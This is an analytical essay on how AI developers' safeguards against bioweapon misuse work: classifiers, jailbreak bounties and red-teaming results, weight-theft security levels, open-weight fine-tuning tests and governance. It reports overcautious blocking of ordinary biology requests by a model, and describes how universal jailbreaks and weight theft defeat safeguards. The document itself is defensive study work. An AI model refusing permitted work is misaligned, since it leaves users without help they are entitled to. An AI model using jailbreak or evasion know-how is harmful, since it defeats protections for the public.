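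The estimate can account for how widely Google will release the model and how often people have attempted such misuse before. Past attempts are a poor guide for biological weapons because they are so rare. Even after three years with no attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about one a year, at the usual 95% confidence level.

### A request's path through the safeguards

If someone with a biology degree asks a chatbot to help fix a failed step in growing a dangerous virus, the first barrier is the model's training to refuse. Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data, as Anthropic has done to some extent, so that the model has less of that information to give.

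Anthropic says widely known universal jailbreaks get past the refusals of most current models, so the next barrier, the classifier, is important. To build a classifier, Anthropic writes a "constitution", a set of rules about which content to block and which to allow. It produces training examples that follow these rules and trains a small model on them.

In May 2025, Anthropic's ASL-3 measures included "more powerful offline classifiers" for monitoring use after the fact. By February 2026, it had lowered their priority because it hadn't found the results "actionable enough". Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety targets, now includes the related goal of having a system by January 2027 that can investigate misuse across many users with little or no human involvement, starting with cyberattacks.

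Once a company has identified a suspicious user, it can close the account and inform the authorities. OpenAI's framework suggests identity checks to stop banned users from opening new accounts. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) lists biological misuse among seven kinds of activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. With one exception, the cases did not involve its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. This is mildly reassuring, but Anthropic can only report the misuse it detected.

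Classifiers protect only the traffic they scan. Customers can also use Claude through Amazon's and Google's cloud services, so Anthropic regularly sends identical test prompts to those services and its own to check that all three block the same content. Anthropic has still left some traffic without classifiers, including its contractors' traffic for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

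### How well the classifiers resist attack

Anthropic's researchers reported their first results in *Constitutional Classifiers* in January 2025. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would make a model protected by the classifiers answer all ten forbidden questions. Nobody succeeded, but this early version blocked too many harmless requests. The researchers then built a more practical version and tested it on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts. The success rate fell from 86% without the classifiers to 4.4% with them. The new version refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and needed 23.7% more computing power. In a public challenge that February, four people got past all eight levels within a week, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

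*Constitutional Classifiers++*, a follow-up paper from January 2026, describes a system in which a lightweight classifier screens all traffic and sends anything suspicious to one that uses more compute. The system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Testers attacked it for 1,700 hours, and no attack got answers to all eight target questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's. The new system clearly causes fewer false alarms, but it's harder to say how much more robust it is, because the earlier 4.4% figure comes from machine-written attempts, while the newer result comes from people who could keep adapting their attacks.

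Anthropic also runs a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. As of February 2026, it paid up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, with smaller rewards for less general ones. More than 100 people a month were trying to get useful answers to eight harmful biology questions. They and other outside testers found jailbreaks, but in limited testing most seemed to make the model's answers worse. Anthropic knew of no publicly available universal jailbreak that had worked since May 2025. It also watches black markets, because a higher price there could tempt people to sell a jailbreak instead of reporting it.

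In October 2026, Anthropic announced that an automated system had outperformed these human testers. Anthropic compared the two on each of the eight bounty questions across three generations of classifiers. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks to months.

In 23 cases, the system found a better attack than any person had submitted. Anthropic can now look for such weaknesses before it releases a classifier, but attackers with similarly capable models could automate their search too, unless the company closed their accounts first. The announcement gives no success rates and does not specify whether any one attack worked on all eight questions.

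Government testers have also found serious weaknesses. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's work with the American and British government bodies that test AI models. The testers found flaws in its early classifiers, which Anthropic patched. They also developed a universal jailbreak that led Anthropic to change the design of its safeguards, because patching that one attack would not have been enough.

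None of these results shows which company is best protected. GPT-6 Astra refused more than 97% of biological jailbreak prompts, but OpenAI's figure excludes the classifiers, while Anthropic's bounty tests its own. Google DeepMind's framework calls for testing but sets no score for its safeguards to reach. There is also no agreed scale for how serious a jailbreak is, as Anthropic pointed out when it proposed one. Government testers could make the results comparable by giving every company's finished product the same secret questions and attacking each for the same number of hours.

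### When several layers fail together

Several imperfect layers can give strong protection if they fail for different reasons. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model fails to refuse 10% of disguised weapons requests, the classifier misses 5% of those, and later monitoring misses half of the rest. If the failures are independent, the chance that a disguised request gets a dangerous answer and nobody notices is 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.50, or 0.25%.

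| Case | Refusal fails | Classifier misses | Monitoring misses | Unnoticed dangerous answers per 10,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures are independent | 10% | 5% | 50% | 25 |
| Every request uses a jailbreak that defeats refusal and the classifier | 100% | 100% | 50% | 5,000 |
| Every request uses a jailbreak that defeats all three layers | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10,000 |
| 2% of requests use the jailbreak that defeats refusal and the classifier | Mixed | Mixed | 50% | About 125 |

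In the last case, the 2% of requests that use the jailbreak produce 100 of the 125 unnoticed answers. Halving the number of these requests would reduce the total to about 75, while halving the classifier's ordinary miss rate would reduce it only to about 112. Once the ordinary miss rate is low, a company gains more from finding and fixing shared weaknesses than from lowering that rate further.

Layers of safeguards are likely to share weaknesses when they check the same text or were trained on similar examples. Identity checks fail for other reasons, because disguising a question doesn't hide who is asking it. This is a good reason to add trust-based access, even where a company believes its classifiers are robust.

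The calculation also shows why universal jailbreaks worry Anthropic most. The company expects a novice to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. If the refusal and the classifier fail independently, only 1 request in 200 gets past both, so getting 30 answers would take about 6,000 attempts, and the thousands of failures would be conspicuous. A reliable universal jailbreak might reduce the number of attempts needed to 30.

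### Why most flags are false alarms

Attackers are so rare that even an accurate classifier will mostly flag innocent people. Suppose a service receives 100 million requests a day, of which 100 come from people who want a weapon. A classifier that catches 95% of these will flag 95. If it wrongly flags 0.05% of the other requests, the rate at which Anthropic's 2026 system refused ordinary traffic, it will also produce about 50,000 false alarms, so only about 1 flag in 530 will be correct.

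Catching every attacker would raise the number of real flags only from 95 to 100. Reducing false alarms helps much more. If a second check cleared 99% of the false alarms and kept 95% of the real flags, about 500 false flags and 90 real ones would remain, so about 15% would be real. A team of investigators could handle that number. The volume of false alarms may be part of the reason Anthropic found later monitoring hard to act on, though the company has not said so.

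The strength of evidence a company needs depends on how it plans to respond. If it blocks a request by mistake, the user doesn't get an answer but can often rephrase the question. Closing an account or calling the police can seriously harm an innocent person, so a single flag should rarely be enough for either.

Checking an account's history helps with most users, but not with the scientists who most need the model. If false alarms were random, someone who made 100 harmless requests would have only about a 2 in 100,000 chance of getting three or more flags. But false alarms aren't random, and a virologist may set off the classifier every working day, so developers can't use repeated flags to tell an attacker from these scientists.

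### Finding and repairing jailbreaks

Before it first activated the ASL-3 protections, Anthropic expected that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. An attacker working on a 90-day project would therefore have such a jailbreak for at most 9 to 18 days. Anthropic considered this tolerable because it expected most novices to need help throughout a long project.

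The company acknowledges that someone might instead get a detailed plan in a single session and carry it out without further help, and it is less confident in its safeguards in that case. This is probably the weakest part of its argument, and it will get weaker as models improve, because a model that can work through a long task by itself can provide more help in one session. Researchers could test how much continued access matters by running a laboratory trial in which some participants have the model for one day and others have it for the whole project.

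By February 2026, Anthropic had found no public universal jailbreak in more than six months, which was better than it had estimated. But repairing the ones that testers reported privately had taken longer than it hoped. When Anthropic decides how to respond to a jailbreak, it considers how widely known the jailbreak is, how much of the model's ability it preserves, how much work a repair would take and how the repair would affect legitimate users. Anthropic usually runs a special bounty before it makes a major change to the classifiers. The bounty makes the new version safer but can delay it.

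An attacker could also buy a secret jailbreak. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely, because the seller would need buyers who would not report the jailbreak for the reward, and the purchase could expose the attacker. A well-funded group might accept that risk.

### Claude Fable 5 and the cost to science

As of February 2026, Anthropic had not extended its classifiers to all the biology that could contribute to a novel weapon. It worried about slowing useful research and wasn't sure that any way of making the risk very low would do society more good than harm. Four months later, it released Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, with almost all biology blocked.

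When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the system sends it to a less capable model, which Anthropic calls a fallback. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Blocking broadly let people use the model for other subjects in the meantime. The company's 2025 policy had suggested switching to a weaker model for one subject as a temporary measure.

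The safeguards frustrated many people who had no interest in weapons. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some users' sessions stopped mid-task. After Anthropic loosened the rules, one person joked that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made".

Anthropic loosened these safeguards in August 2026, after spending several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail. It asked internal and external experts for comments, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Most of the benefit goes to students, doctors, nurses, and patients asking about symptoms or lab results.

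Professional biologists gain much less. As of that announcement, Fable 5 still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic said the model was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Biologists' work can look like an attacker's. For example, scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom.

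Anthropic checked that the new classifier still "generally" caught harmful and dual-use requests, but did not publish how many were missed before or after the change. The 85% figure therefore measures the gain in convenience but not any loss of safety. Anthropic could publish an overall miss rate without telling attackers which requests get through.

The fallback to Opus 5 also addresses only part of the danger. It denies an attacker the extra ability of Fable 5, which matters most for novel weapons. But Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having crossed the lower weapons threshold too, so Opus 5 needs its own classifiers.

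### Trusted access for biologists

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professional scientists access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that allow more biology work. OpenAI's framework provides for identity checks, usage limits and gradual expansion of access to wider groups of users.

By February 2026, Anthropic was exempting some customers from its classifiers altogether. One large life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other people had them. Anthropic was also willing to serve any number of authorised users on the US government's secret and top secret networks. Millions of people hold the necessary clearances, but they can use the model only on those isolated networks.

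Since November 2025, Anthropic has granted exemptions to the individual employees of a large organisation who need them, rather than to the whole organisation. It still reviews the organisation's security and now also considers whether the organisation's work could substantially increase the overall risk of harm. It monitors how exempt customers use the model and searches for leaked login keys.

Stolen accounts may be a bigger problem than malicious scientists. Suppose one exempt user in a million wants a weapon, and thieves take over one account in a thousand each year. Among 10,000 exempt users, there would be a 1% chance of at least one malicious scientist, but about ten stolen accounts a year. Most thieves would want something other than a weapon, such as free use of the model or company secrets, but some might sell access to anyone who paid.

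Account security therefore deserves at least as much attention as vetting. Companies can also limit how someone could misuse a stolen account by loosening safeguards only for the subjects its owner works on. A laboratory that develops flu vaccines needs detailed help with influenza but has little need for the same help with nerve agents.

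## Protecting model weights from theft

A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model cheaply and without the developer's safeguards. A report on securing weights by the policy research organisation RAND (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of generating text at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or word fragments. At that price, a thief could produce about 750,000 words for $5. The thief would also need to know the model's architecture, or how its parts fit together, but might be able to work this out from the weights.

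The size of model weights helps defenders. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, so an engineer can't memorise them as they could the main points of an architecture. If a model fills two terabytes and the system lets out at most one megabyte a second, copying it takes about 23 days. At a hundred megabytes a second, it takes less than six hours. Anthropic announced limits on how fast data can leave its systems when it activated ASL-3. Some experts RAND consulted thought such limits would stop many thefts at little cost, while others thought they would be ineffective and would seriously disrupt legitimate work.

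### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights or get closer to them, from guessing passwords to bribing staff. It sorted attackers into five groups by their resources and skill, then defined a security level (SL) for each group as the protection that would probably stop it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of the measures RAND suggests |
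|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Extra login checks, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, two independent layers of security |
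| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. Protection against employees starts only at SL3, although RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a company at SL2.

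The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed about the top levels. Some believed the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others believed nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. A company's claim to have reached SL4 would therefore be much harder to verify than a claim to have reached SL2. RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024 and thought it would probably require help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has since proposed a first version of a standard for SL5.

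RAND defines its levels by the attacker, so the measures each level requires must become stricter as attackers improve. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, warns that AI models will increasingly help attackers who have fewer resources. RAND planned for attackers with many zero-day exploits only at SL4 and above, but a criminal gang with unrestricted use of a model like GPT-6 Astra, which can find unknown flaws by itself, might soon have them too. Measures that met SL3 in 2024 may no longer be enough to stop such a gang.

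### What each company requires

Of the three developers, Anthropic gives the most detail about which thieves its security should stop. Its current policy keeps the ASL-3 protections but doesn't list the security measures, so its May 2025 policy still has the fullest public description.

| | Anthropic, ASL-3 | OpenAI, High | Google DeepMind, Security Level 2+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers covered | Activist hackers, criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, employees without access to systems that process weights, states using broad and untargeted methods | "External and internal adversaries" | Insiders and well-resourced groups other than states |
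| Attackers left out | States that target Anthropic specifically, about ten other groups with state-level resources, employees who have or can request access to systems that process weights | None named | Well-resourced states, by implication |

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard requires tight control of access, checks on the software and hardware Anthropic buys, traps for intruders, and independent testing by expert hackers. Anthropic must also document how it meets the standard when a partner company runs the model. It expected ASL-3 security to occupy roughly 5–10% of its employees.

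Under Anthropic's plan from October 2024, an employee who wanted access to the weights would have to give a reason, get a colleague's approval and confirm their identity with a physical device. Access would be temporary and as narrow as possible. Anthropic also planned to plant fake weights as bait and search its premises for listening devices. The plan was not binding, so these measures may not all be in place.

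OpenAI requires strict limits on access to High models, strong login checks, and approval by more than one person for changes to critical systems. Staff must be on call at all hours to respond to break-ins. Outside auditors check the controls, and OpenAI promises to publish summaries of the main findings. These are sound practices, but OpenAI doesn't specify which attackers the controls must defeat, so auditors could confirm that every control exists without showing whether together they would stop a crime syndicate or a foreign intelligence agency.

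Google DeepMind recommends Security Level 2+, which it introduced in April 2026, for all three of its misuse thresholds. This level is RAND's SL2 with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. The additions may include background checks, a dedicated insider-risk team, a search of the training data for signs of tampering, and staff who look for intruders around the clock.

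RAND's SL3 should stop much the same attackers, but Google DeepMind's version of SL3 adds further measures, including some that prevent any one person from accessing the weights alone. This difference is important because background checks make the company less likely to hire a thief, but requiring two people to approve access can stop an employee who tries to steal the weights. Google DeepMind notes that its actual security may often exceed its recommendations.

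Google DeepMind's reasons for stopping at 2+ differ by threat. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it argues that the people who would gain most from the model have low to medium resources and are unlikely to be able to steal it. This assumes that the thief and the weapon-maker are the same person. A skilled gang might steal the model and sell copies to people who couldn't have stolen it themselves.

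Google DeepMind accepts that well-resourced states might want a model that can help with cyberattacks, but it thinks the benefits of higher security probably don't justify slowing innovation, because defenders could respond to a theft with automated defences. That argument is reasonable only where defenders already have an equally good model and can fix flaws quickly.

### Anthropic's exclusion of insiders

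On 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders its standard covers, calling the change a minor revision. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled employee working for a foreign intelligence agency. The new version excluded every "sophisticated" insider, whoever they worked for.

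The word "sophisticated" is misleading here, because it refers to access rather than skill. It covers any employee who has continuing access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. Anthropic didn't say how many people that was, and it is unclear whether the term also covers staff at the cloud companies that run Claude in their data centres.

Anthropic's main reason was that a universal jailbreak was more likely than a theft to give many people a model without safeguards. Anthropic also argued that employees added little to the overall risk because relatively few of them could steal the weights. A company has strong commercial reasons to keep this group small and vet its members carefully, which supports the argument.

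Critics answered that thieves may want a model for profit rather than for weapons. That incentive grows as models become more valuable, and a stolen model could then spread widely. They also pointed out that hackers often break in by taking over an employee's account. The standard still covers crime syndicates, but if Anthropic's defences can't stop an employee with access to the weights, they may not stop a syndicate that has taken over that employee's computer. RAND's analysis supports this objection, as it found that measures against insiders also reduce the risk from outsiders who pose as them.

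Anthropic's comparison of theft with jailbreaks also depends on how long each kind of access lasts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each year there is a 50% chance of a universal jailbreak that gives 1,000 would-be attackers a model without safeguards for ten days before Anthropic fixes the flaw. The expected exposure is 5,000 attacker-days a year. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that someone steals the weights and posts them online, where the same 1,000 people can use them indefinitely. That adds 3,650 expected attacker-days in the first year, and a total of 7,300 by the end of the second. Even an unlikely theft can matter as much as a fairly likely jailbreak if the thief shares the model.

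Anthropic's reasoning is stronger if the thief keeps the model private, as a rival company probably would. Anthropic could have supported its case by publishing roughly how many employees the change excluded and which controls still applied to them.

### The gap between ASL-3 and SL4

ASL-3 covers many of the attackers in RAND's SL3, but not the insiders with the most access. That is more protection than Anthropic recommends to the industry for models that help people with basic training make known weapons. For those models, it recommends precautions against opportunistic theft, such as central control over which software employees can install.

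For models that cross its novel-weapons threshold, Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", enough to stop most standard operations by leading state hackers. Its own plan is less ambitious. Anthropic promises to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more of the ways people could use such a model, and to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the most worrying threats.

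| | What Anthropic recommends to the industry | What Anthropic promises to do itself |
|---|---|---|
| Non-novel weapons threshold | Precautions against opportunistic theft | ASL-3 or better |
| Novel weapons threshold | Roughly SL4, depending on the strongest plausible attackers | At least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more uses |

In May 2025, Anthropic still expected its upper weapons threshold to require ASL-4, a stricter standard that would protect model weights from theft by states. It dropped that expectation when it rewrote its framework in February 2026, arguing that it couldn't commit unconditionally to its own recommendations because one company can't make the whole industry safe.

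This argument has some force for security, because a state that can't steal Claude may steal an equally capable model from a less careful company. But Anthropic can protect its own weights without anyone else's cooperation, and doing so leaves thieves one fewer dangerous model to take. The stronger argument against SL4 is that RAND expected it to require much greater sacrifices of productivity and convenience than SL3, and possibly changes to how companies set up their data centres.

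The gap could matter soon, since Anthropic judged in June 2026 that Mythos 5 was close to the novel-weapons threshold. Anthropic's safety roadmap includes two security goals, but neither commits it to SL4. One is to make a strong majority of the general security improvements on a list by July 2027. The other is to research unconventional defences against the world's best-resourced attackers. In May 2026, Anthropic postponed the first phase of that research from mid-May to the end of September to move people and money to the general security improvements.

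Anthropic also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within the next one or two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. RAND recommends isolated storage for SL4 and a completely isolated network for SL5. If Anthropic is right, SL5 is out of reach for now and SL4 will be hard to achieve in time. Anthropic's timetable is already tight, because it thought its models could plausibly automate the work of large research teams by early 2027, before the deadline for its security improvements. It recommends roughly SL4 for those models too.

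It is sensible to fix known weaknesses before doing speculative research, because attackers usually choose the easiest way in. But Anthropic could also state which of RAND's security levels it thinks it currently meets, and have an outside reviewer check this. That would give the public a clearer idea of the gap without revealing the weaknesses.

### Releasing weights on purpose

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can get them without stealing them. Researchers can then study the model closely, and hospitals can run it without sending patients' records to another company. But the developer can't recall the copies, and anyone with enough skill and computing power can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. Anthropic warned in its 2025 policy that it might be difficult or impossible for a model with public weights to pass the jailbreak tests that ASL-3 required.

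The safety of an open release therefore depends mainly on what the model can do after someone has removed its safeguards. OpenAI tried to measure this before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers simulated a well-equipped attacker using the larger model and a method they called malicious fine-tuning. They trained the model to stop refusing requests, then to do as well as possible in two dangerous areas. For biology, they gave it web browsing and trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats. For cyberattacks, they trained it on hacking challenges in which it could write and run code.

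Even after this training, the model did worse overall than OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI had rated below High in both areas. The model was slightly better than other open models at some biological tasks, but OpenAI concluded that it did not substantially advance the capabilities already publicly available. These results contributed to the decision to release it.

The method was a clear improvement on testing only the version that refuses, but it couldn't establish a permanent upper limit on the model's capabilities. OpenAI measured what its own researchers could get from the model in the summer of 2025, and other people can keep improving it for years with better training methods and tools. The model's margin below the High threshold may also have been small, since OpenAI had started treating ChatGPT agent as High for biology less than three weeks before this model's release.

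A later laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no clear benefit to novices, which is mildly reassuring about models of that generation. But it gives little reason to trust an open release of a much stronger model.

Researchers have also made some progress on safeguards that keep working after a model's weights are released. In August 2025, a team that included EleutherAI, a non-profit AI laboratory, and the UK's AI Security Institute reported that models trained on data filtered to remove dangerous biology still lacked much of that knowledge after extensive retraining on about 300 million tokens of related text. But the models could use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool. Filtering therefore makes an open model less useful to someone who doesn't know where to find this information, but helps much less against someone who already has the right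 papers.

### Google DeepMind's exception for open release

Google DeepMind's framework allows the open release of a model that has reached a Critical Capability Level. Normally, the company must apply the recommended security to such a model or judge that its existing security is adequate. It can instead decide that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks".

This exception replaces only the security requirement. Before releasing the model to the public, Google DeepMind must still prepare a safety case and judge the remaining risk acceptable. That would be difficult for a dangerous open model, because the company could no longer monitor its users, close their accounts or repair jailbreaks. The safety case would have to rely on other evidence, for example that retraining could not restore the dangerous ability or that equally capable models were already public.

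The exception is therefore narrower than it first appears, but it still leaves a lot to Google DeepMind's judgement. The company doesn't explain how it would weigh a benefit to science against a small chance of mass deaths, or how far into the future it would count the risks. It also doesn't require a test like OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning. It could add this requirement to its framework and publish the results before any open release, while it can still cancel the release.

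## Who decides that the safeguards are enough, and how rivals affect the decision

Under all three frameworks, the company that built a model decides whether its safeguards are good enough, and no outsider has to agree first. The companies differ in what staff must write down before the decision, who makes the decision, and how much the public can find out.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
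|---|---|---|---|
| Main document | Risk Report, every three to six months | Capabilities Report and Safeguards Report | Assessment of the remaining risk, plus a safety case at a Critical Capability Level (CCL) |
| Who reviews it | Staff, and usually some trusted outsiders | Safety Advisory Group | Legal, compliance and safety reviewers |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses | "The appropriate governance function" |
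| Who can overrule | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve if a comparison with rivals plays a major role | Board | Not stated |
| What outsiders see | Public version of the report, with a notice of each redaction | Summary of tests, reasoning and safeguards for major releases | Model cards; information for governments if a CCL model poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety |

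### How each company reaches a decision

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's experts draft the Risk Report and other staff look for gaps in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of applying the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. After deciding, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate group of trustees that helps choose the board.

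Anthropic doesn't write a Risk Report for each release, so the Responsible Scaling Officer approves models that come out between reports. A report must also cover models that only Anthropic's staff use, but only if they pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier models did. An unreleased model that was unusually good at designing pathogens would not have to be included for that reason alone. This exclusion is reasonable while nobody outside Anthropic can use the model, but less so if somebody might steal it.

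At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group can recommend a release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or propose stricter conditions. The chief executive, or someone they choose, makes the decision and may accept any remaining risk. That person also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, and can decide without waiting for the group's advice. Within the company, only the board can overrule the chief executive.

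The group also depends on the staff who prepare its evidence. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI replied that the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

OpenAI proposed a stronger check on training in September 2026. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), several senior managers would review the safety argument for a training run, and any one could veto the run. Performance reviews for the managers responsible for the training would also consider its safety. OpenAI had begun to apply these guidelines, but they cover training, where the company's main concern is misaligned models. Under the Preparedness Framework, one person can still approve a release that carries a risk of misuse.

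Google DeepMind doesn't say who belongs to the governance function that accepts the remaining risk. The same function must also review any important change to a safety case after release.

### Inside a safety case

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "releasing this model to the public will not materially raise the chance of a biological attack", and breaks it into smaller claims that evidence can support. These might be that classifiers stop nearly all dangerous requests, that staff fix jailbreaks before anyone can finish a weapons project, that vetted customers don't pass on their access, and that thieves can't get the model's weights.

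If the conclusion needs all four of these claims, it is less certain than any of them. A reviewer who was 95% sure of each, and thought they could fail independently, should be only about 81% sure that all four were true. A good reviewer therefore looks for the claims the conclusion can't do without. For instance, the claim about customers matters less if the classifiers would stop an attack even after a vetted customer had shared a password.

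The aviation and nuclear industries already use safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. In its September guidelines, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous for AI, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody has studied. Although engineers can test a wing beyond any load it will meet in flight, AI testers can't try every jailbreak that people will invent after a model's release.

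One partial remedy is to write down in advance what would make the argument fail. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to recording why it considers a risk acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might no longer hold. In the example above, one condition could be a jailbreak that stays public for more than a week. With a condition that specific, staff could recognise the failure when it happened, instead of debating it while customers were using the model.

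Like safety cases, Anthropic's Risk Reports set out arguments and evidence. A safety case has to show that the risk is acceptably low, whereas Anthropic could conclude in a Risk Report that the risk is high and explain why it still plans to continue.

### How much remaining risk is acceptable

None of the companies gives a number for the risk it will accept. OpenAI's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind asks whether its safeguards have reduced the increase in the likelihood of harm to an acceptable level. Anthropic explains in its Risk Reports whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks.

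These standards can lead to different decisions. Suppose a model adds a 1% chance each year of an attack that kills 100,000 people (1,000 expected deaths a year), but probably saves 5,000 lives a year by speeding up medical research. Anthropic's comparison would favour release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group would have to decide whether a 1% chance was small enough, and the factors listed for that judgement don't include benefits. Google DeepMind wants safeguards in proportion to the risk, "balancing safety with innovation", so it could count the benefits too.

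Counting benefits is reasonable, since a safeguard that blocks medical research can lead to deaths. But the company also earns money from the release, and its estimate of the danger is likely to be very rough. If the true chance of an attack were 5% instead of 1%, the expected deaths would equal the lives saved, and the company's tests might not detect the difference. A company could reduce this problem by publishing a range for each estimate and explaining which end it used.

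### The promise that Anthropic withdrew

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to keep the risks from its models acceptable whatever its rivals did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that promise with a list of what the company plans to do by itself and a more demanding list of what it recommends for the whole industry.

For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that using or stealing their models will not make people significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this recommendation itself at its threshold for non-novel weapons, but doesn't say the same about its threshold for novel ones. It can change the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, though it says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it has failed to reach it.

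Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which no company can get the result everyone wants by acting alone. Society faces the combined risk from every developer's models. Anthropic argues that if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development, and the more careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The table shows how this could work with two developers and invented numbers.

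| Who holds back | Chance of a catastrophe in a year |
|---|---|
| Neither | 5% |
| One | 4% |
| Both | 1% |

A company that holds back alone lowers the risk by one percentage point, while two that hold back together lower it by four. But if holding back alone also ended safety research that had been keeping the risk two points lower, the total risk would rise from 5% to 6%.

Anthropic's conclusion depends on how much its safety research reduces the risk and how soon a pause would end that research. A short pause would probably end very little of it. The argument is also weaker for a company that is ahead of its rivals, because attackers can't go elsewhere for help that only one model can give. Anthropic acknowledged in February that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. It gave up a firm promise because it thought keeping it might later do harm. It could instead have kept the promise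 and added an exception for that case.

### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic restored part of the old promise in Appendix A of the new policy, but only for certain situations.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay development and release? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | A strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, if necessary, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
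| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction in risk | Yes, if necessary |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

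"Highly capable" here means that a model has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. A model that crossed only the novel-weapons threshold would not trigger the promise to delay, even if no rival had anything like it. Yet in that case a pause by one company would clearly reduce the risk of misuse, since attackers would have no comparable model to use instead.

Anthropic also makes no promise to delay when several companies are close together and at least one has weak safeguards. This may well be the most likely situation, but the omission is consistent with Anthropic's argument about collective action, which is strongest in this case. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases that the appendix doesn't cover, and its pause on general releases in November 2026 suggests that it means this. But it could still decide not to pause without breaking that commitment.

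### The clauses about rivals

All three companies let a rival's model affect their decisions. They base this on marginal risk, the risk that their own model adds to what other available models already pose.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the clause applies | When Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk high and partly relies on marginal risk to justify going ahead | When OpenAI has "rigorously" confirmed that a rival released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Whenever the company assesses the remaining risk of a model at one of its misuse thresholds |
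| What may change | Whether to go ahead | How strong the safeguards in that risk area must be | How strong the safeguards and security must be |
| Main conditions | Analysis of competitors, benefits and Anthropic's own efforts to get regulators to act | No meaningful increase in overall risk; safeguards stay stronger than the rival's | None specific to rivals |
| Who approves | Board and Trust, if marginal risk plays a major role | Chief executive or the person chosen | The governance function |
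| What the company must disclose | The analysis, in its Risk Report | The adjustment, with information showing that it is still stricter than the rival | Nothing specific to rivals |

Anthropic's clause has the strongest internal check, because the people who want to go ahead must persuade two other bodies. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal risk is small. Without that promise, every developer could truthfully describe its own contribution to the risk as minor while the total risk became intolerable.

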